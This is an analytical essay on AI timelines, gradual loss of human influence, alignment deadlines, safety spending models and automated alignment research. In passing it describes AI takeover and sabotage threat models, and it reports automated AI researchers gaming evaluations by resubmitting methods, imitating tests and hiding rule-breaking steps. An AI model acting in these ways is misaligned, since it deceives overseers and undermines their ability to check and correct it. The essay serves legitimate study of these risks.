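The assumption that AI could make institutions less dependent on people is fairly safe. The conclusion depends more on whether votes and laws would fail without this dependence, and whether people could recover their influence later.

The historical evidence that people's influence depends on being needed is mixed. In Millidge's account of feudalism, landowners depended entirely on tenant farmers and still took almost everything the farmers produced above subsistence. Norway's example suggests that strong institutions can keep a government responsive even when it has a large income that does not come from taxpayers' work. Explicit control, such as voting, may therefore matter more than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. But every democracy so far has relied on human soldiers, officials and workers, so nobody knows how well explicit control would work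 alone.

The claim that the loss would be permanent has the least evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to take them back, and that depending on AI does not necessarily disempower them. The loss would be permanent only if there were also no realistic way to restore human influence.

Kulveit and colleagues describe one way people could gradually lose the ability to run institutions without AI. People stop training for work that they expect AI to take over, so after a generation there may be nobody left who could run a tax office or a power grid without it. AI security forces could also make revolt hopeless. These mechanisms are plausible, but they do not support a precise probability. In 2024 the researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a personal estimate of a 50% chance that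 humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that ended in extinction.

How much automation it would take for people to lose influence depends on the kind of influence. Economic influence would probably last until AI could do nearly everything, because workers can still earn a large share of income when 90% of tasks are automated, if AI output is plentiful and the remaining tasks are essential.

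Government revenue would also shift slowly. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. If $L$ is the labour share, the part of its revenue that comes from capital is

$$\frac{1-L}{1+L}$$

At today's labour share of about 60%, capital provides 25% of revenue. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030, where the labour share falls to 45%, capital provides 38%. The labour share would have to fall to about 14% for capital to provide 75%, which is the share of revenue that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, according to Drago and Laine.

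People could lose political influence many years before AI can do most productive work. Soldiers, police and senior officials are a small part of the workforce, so a ruler could replace them with obedient AI while most people still had jobs. The result would be an unusually secure dictatorship under human control. The ruler would still need taxes from workers, and so would have some reason to keep them healthy and educated.

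## What the forecast dates imply for alignment work

If people can lose political influence years before AI does most work, the date on which it does most work may be the wrong one for alignment researchers to plan around. The argument that they have a deadline at all rests on three premises:

1. Alignment has to be good enough before AI systems hold work from which people cannot remove them.
2. Many forecasts put that point within a few years or decades.
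3. Alignment research takes years, and so do the laws and institutions needed to apply it.

The latest safe starting date is the deadline minus the time the work takes. If the deadline is 2040 and the work takes eight years, it can start as late as 2032. If the deadline is 2030, work that starts today will finish about four years late, and more research will not be enough unless someone also postpones the deadline. The argument can therefore support a research programme or a slowdown in AI development, depending on the dates.

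It also depends on why people could not remove the AI. A hospital might be unable to switch off its scheduling system because no employee remembers how to schedule without it. But a system that had copied itself onto thousands of computers around the world would be hard to remove even if it had never done any paid work.

### Which threshold sets the deadline

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) suggests planning around the point when AI dramatically changes civilisation. Ord's examples are AI that could take over if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Plans that mature after such a point are likely to be badly disrupted. But these three kinds of AI could arrive many years apart.

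AI will probably automate AI research before most other work. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), AI could already automate a major part of AI research and development, including much of the checking of code. Kokotajlo complains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when automating them last would be much safer for the world. Once AI designs its successors, a misaligned system could sabotage the work meant to align the next one, and people might no longer understand the research well enough to notice.

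Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If Kokotajlo's forecast is right, someone who started alignment work in 2032 to be ready by then would begin several years after AI had taken over AI research.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that safety measures respond to what AI can do, while help for displaced workers can respond to job losses as they appear. They suggest that planners drop the assumptions behind late forecast dates if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either could happen while unemployment is still normal.

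Other thresholds may come later. In *Self-sufficient AI*, published in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) asks when an AI population could become self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to repair power lines, mine quartz, make chips and build data centres. AI systems that killed everyone before reaching this point would eventually shut down.

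Self-sufficiency is a demanding threshold, but it differs from automating most labour because robots would not have to be cheaper than human workers, and AI would not have to teach children or cut hair. AI would also have to be deployed, since AI that could run power stations is not self-sufficient while people still run them all. Cotra expects deployment to add no more than a couple of years, because the AI industry is lightly regulated and eager to automate itself. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

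An AI takeover could succeed before AI is self-sufficient, because AI systems might control the world while still depending on people for physical work, which they could obtain through manipulation or coercion. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before introducing safeguards. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra calls self-sufficiency a late milestone and suggests that weaker milestones may be more useful for policy, such as ones based on how many people a given population of AI systems needs and whether those people must be experts or can just follow the AI's instructions.

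| Threshold | One forecaster's date | What people could lose |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all AI research | Kokotajlo: slightly more likely than not in 2027 | The ability to check how new systems are made |
| AI can sustain itself without people | Cotra: more likely than not by 2036 | The protection of being needed by AI |
| AI can do all work | Erdil: median of 2040 | Wages, and the leverage that comes with work |

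The gaps between the rows partly reflect how fast each forecaster expects AI to improve. The order of the rows is more reliable than the number of years between them, because AI research needs few robots, self-sufficiency needs many, and full automation needs robots that can do everything.

### Why the median date is a poor guide

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that the deadline is 2030 and a 70% chance that it is 2045. The funder can afford one of two projects. The first develops tests for hidden goals in current AI models, and the second trains a new generation of alignment researchers. The table uses invented numbers to show how many percentage points each project would take off the risk of catastrophe.

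| Project | If the deadline is 2030 | If the deadline is 2045 | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for current models | 4 | 1 | 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 |
| Training new researchers | 0 | 2 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 |

When the 2030 and 2045 deadlines are weighted by their probabilities, the tests achieve more than the training, and they would for any chance of a 2030 deadline above 20%. A funder who planned only for 2045, the median date, would choose the training.

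An early deadline does not always favour quick projects, though. If the training lowered the risk by three points in 2045, its expected reduction would be 2.1 points, making it the better choice. It would also be the better choice if the problem were so hard that the tests could lower the risk by only one point before 2030. The funder's forecast is the same in all of these cases. They differ in how much extra work would achieve by each date, which forecasters of AI rarely estimate.

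Extra work may achieve more if the deadline is early. If the number of researchers keeps growing, fewer of them will have worked on the problem by then, so one more makes a bigger difference. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, credits this argument to Owen Cotton-Barratt. Suppose researchers will have put in 1,000 years of work by a 2030 deadline or 20,000 by a 2045 deadline, and each doubling of the total lowers the risk by the same amount. An extra year of work now would then be worth 20 times as much if the deadline is 2030. If the chance of that deadline is 30% and the chance of the 2045 deadline is 70%, the 2030 case would account for about 90% of the extra work's expected value.

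That result depends heavily on the assumption about doublings. If the first 10,000 years of work achieve nothing without the next 5,000, an extra year would be worthless under the early deadline.

### What to do early and what to leave until later

In his 2014 essay, Ord also gives a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so early work may solve the wrong problem. Someone who spent a decade on one approach to AI safety might find that AI had developed differently than expected, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

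Other work is more valuable early:

- **Course setting:** Finding out that a field is working on the wrong problem saves more effort the sooner it happens.
- **Self-improvement:** A researcher who trains early has more years in which to use the training.
- **Growth:** An hour spent recruiting people could lead to a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth:** Some research has to happen in sequence. Three two-year studies that each depend on the one before take six years, however many people work on them.

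Ord therefore recommended a decade of mostly building up people, money and influence, followed by more research on specific risks. Experts surveyed at the time gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and the most prominent researchers gave 2050. The recommended decade ended in 2024, and researchers can now study systems that may resemble the dangerous ones, so the difficulty of predicting which work will be useful is a weaker reason to wait than it was. The need to do some research in sequence has become more of a problem, because a six-year sequence that starts now will not finish until the end of 2032.

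Ord's *Broad Timelines* gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away. People who hear only the median tend to plan for that year. Even Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast, with a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was wide. It gave a 28% chance of such AI arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 37% later. Under that forecast, a policymaker who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

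Ord uses the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the book would more likely than not be too late. Ord adds that quick projects have another advantage because safety work is more neglected now than it will be later. After allowing for both the risk of being too late and the greater neglect now, Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time.

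Ord thinks governments prepare too little for early dates, while AI safety specialists may prepare too little for late ones. In an August interview with Wiblin, he accepted that work aimed at early dates is more concrete and more neglected, but still favoured a mix. Work for late dates should also depend less on who is currently in power, because by 2035 the US will have held at least two more presidential elections and different companies may lead in AI.

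### How much to spend

Economists can ask how much a society should pay to lower a risk without knowing exactly when it will arrive. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US government agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per capita.

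How much of that to spend depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's model, AI brings a one-time risk of extinction at the end of a period of $T$ years. Society spends a share $s$ of its output each year until then, which lowers the risk to

$$\delta(s)=(1-\phi)\,\delta_0+\phi\,\delta_0\,e^{-ks}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk with no spending, $\phi$ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and $k$ measures how well the money works. With Jones's assumption about how much people mind giving up consumption, the best level of spending satisfies

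$$k\,\phi\,\delta_0\,v\,e^{-ks}=\frac{1}{(1-s)^2}$$

The left side is the benefit of spending slightly more, where $v$ is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The right side is the loss from consuming slightly less, which rises as people give up more.

Jones's main case has a 1% risk in ten years' time, and spending could remove half of it. Spending one year's output would eliminate half of that removable part, which makes $k$ about 6.9. A life is worth about 180 years of average consumption today, but $v$ is only about 120 because people will be ten years older when the risk arrives and the future counts for slightly less. With no spending, the benefit on the left is about 4.2 and the cost on the right is 1, so spending more is worthwhile. The two sides are equal when society spends 15.8% of its output every year.

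| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of output each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money could remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
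| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The date has little effect on annual spending. Halving the time from ten years to five raises annual spending by only about one percentage point, whereas halving the risk cuts annual spending almost in half. Total spending is lower with an early date, at about 85% of one year's output over five years, compared with about 200% over 20 years. The early date leaves more of the risk in place because society has less time to spend money on reducing it.

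Spending nothing can also be right. If the risk were 0.1%, the first dollar would bring only about 42 cents of benefit. Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The best spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third, where the risk was small or money did little to lower it. The main case is cautious in some respects. It ignores future generations, and it assumes a lower risk than the median estimates of 5% or 10% from the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues.

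The weakest input to Jones's calculation is the effectiveness of the spending. Jones assumes a value rather than estimating it, and nobody has evidence about what spending a year of national output on AI safety would achieve. Gilson (2026) reports that even 1% of US output is more than $310 billion a year. At $150 an hour, that would pay for about a million full-time researchers, far more than anyone could train in a few years, so most of the money would have to go to something else, such as computing power for safety experiments or better security. The calculation is good evidence that a small risk can justify a large effort, but weaker evidence for any particular budget.

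In Jones's model, spending can make AI safer but cannot delay it. Jones told Gilson that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone, because each expects its rivals to continue and thinks it may be safer than they are. He suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

### Whether AI can do the alignment research

People often reply to the deadline argument that AI will do the alignment research too. Anthropic thinks automating this research is increasingly important if safety is to keep up as AI begins to build itself.

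The early results are good where success is easy to measure. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic had a weak AI model teach a stronger one, which imitates the problem of people supervising AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the student reaches its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude then reached 0.97 in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000, according to Anthropic. But The Decoder reports that the improvement disappeared when Anthropic tried the method on a production model.

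A larger study from August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each problem, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier studies, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, and saw how it scored on three to five tests. A method scored zero overall unless it improved the score on every test, which made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single one.

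The best-scoring method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a test that the AI researchers never saw. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced human researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, giving each person up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking about six hours on average. The AI cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the people. The comparison favored the AI, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the AI did no better when it started from a human idea than when it chose its own direction, so human ideas may already add little on problems with good tests.

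That leaves people with the job of making good tests. In its technical report on the weak-teacher experiment, Anthropic calls this the new bottleneck, since AI systems doing research will find ways to score well without solving the problem. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, but the true rate may be higher because they may not have caught every case. Some systems resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, some built training data that imitated the tests, and some hid steps that broke the rules.

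Much of alignment research has no good test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AIs doing the research do not intend to deceive anyone. Developers cannot put a powerful system in charge of something critical to see whether it betrays them. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what it implies. People are often bad at such judgements, and AI that learns from their approval will make the mistakes they are least likely to notice.

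Combining the evidence is also hard. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a misaligned system. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes all three useless, the figure rises to about 5.1%. Adding more tests with the same flaw would never bring it below 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared flaws to be more common in AI research than in human research, because copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes.

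AIs doing alignment research may also make unfamiliar mistakes. An AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test could see it, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Science usually corrects errors through repeated experiments, which is how physicists came to reject the ether that was supposed to carry light. In alignment, the failed experiment could be the release of a misaligned system that nobody can withdraw.

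Automation could speed up the rest of AI research more than alignment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that progress in capabilities is usually easy to measure, while alignment involves many more judgements that are hard to check. Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment and dangerous AI are both six years away. If automation makes alignment research three times faster and capabilities research ten times faster, alignment will take two years but dangerous AI will arrive in about seven months.

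Automating alignment research can still make sense, since people alone might need much longer than the time available. But before AI takes over the research, the first AI systems that do it have to be trustworthy, and people have to be able to check their work. This is easier than aligning superintelligence directly, but it has to be done sooner.

### Postponing the deadline

Kokotajlo doubts that people alone could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times faster than a person, could plausibly do it in a few years. He told 80,000 Hours that three months would be nowhere near enough, partly because a misaligned system might hide the problem until it was too late. He also expects developers to have to stop and redo training runs several times on the way to superintelligence.

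His group therefore wants to change the date. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a plan in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It has four principles:

- **Buy time:** Governments prohibit the rapid acceleration that automated AI research could cause.
- **Make research transparent:** Companies publish how they train their systems. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that they should reveal "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.
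- **Spread AI widely:** Companies in several countries reach similar levels, so that none of them dominates.
- **Keep progress reversible:** If the agreement collapses, each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since it began.

The last principle addresses a danger the delay would create. The world would keep building chips during the agreement, so if the agreement failed, the race might resume with 10 or 100 times as much computing power and less time to react. The plan would put new data centres in other countries or give each side a switch that disables the other's. According to the plan, inspectors could verify such a deal because about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could require companies to declare.

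In this scenario, AI automates most labour before superintelligence arrives. AI reaches the level of top experts in the mid-2030s and stays there while alignment research continues. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and everyone else lives mainly on a citizens' dividend. The plan lowers the risk of a sudden takeover but prevents almost none of the job losses. Whether people kept their influence would therefore depend on votes and the dividend.

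The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like this plan at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the AI race continues. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that politicians may never connect AI with policy towards China in the way the plan requires, and that a government worried enough to sign such a deal might take over the AI companies instead. Kokotajlo now favours a smaller first step, in which the US regulates its own companies and then invites China to do the same. One proposal would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research.

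### Those who would respond differently

Erdil also expects full automation within a few decades, but thinks it is too early to pause. He and Kokotajlo also disagree about how well future AI systems would treat people, and about whether the fairly pleasant behaviour of current systems is good evidence of this. Still, they told Patel that their odds of an intelligence explosion are not hugely different and that the world needs a serious plan in either case. Both want the US to stop antagonising China if safety may later require a treaty. Erdil's odds of about one in five may not justify stopping now, but they easily justify preparing to stop.

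Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize, who included Erdil, also forecast full automation but are not alarmed by it. In *Life after work*, they argue that other income would more than replace lost wages. This addresses a worry about poverty but not the first premise of the deadline argument, because people would receive that income only if they, or AI systems acting for them, still controlled the companies and governments that paid it.

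Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put less weight on when AI reaches a given level of capability, because they expect organisations to set the pace of change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience includes secure software and hospitals that can work during a cyberattack. Such measures are attractive when the date is uncertain, because they help whether powerful AI arrives in 2028 or 2048. They would help most against misuse and limited failures, and less against AI that could outwit the people maintaining the defences.

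Narayanan also told AI researchers in July that they should set clear boundaries on what they hand over to AI, and that accepting the loss of their work would cause a stronger political backlash. If companies kept people in charge of key decisions in AI research, they could delay the earliest threshold even as AI became able to cross it. Competition makes this hard for one company to do alone, which is the same problem Jones describes.

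Economists have begun to treat the matter as urgent too. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence letter organised by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. They warned that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could displace workers on a large scale, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). They want leaders to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

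The letter matters because people can sign it without agreeing on a date. Most economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected only modest growth, yet someone with that forecast could sign it, since "may" covers a small chance of a much larger effect. But the letter mainly concerns jobs and living standards, and institutions that help displaced workers would do little to stop a misaligned system. A government that takes five years to build new institutions would have them by the end of 2031, well before Erdil's median date for full automation but after the date by which Kokotajlo expects AI to be doing all AI research.
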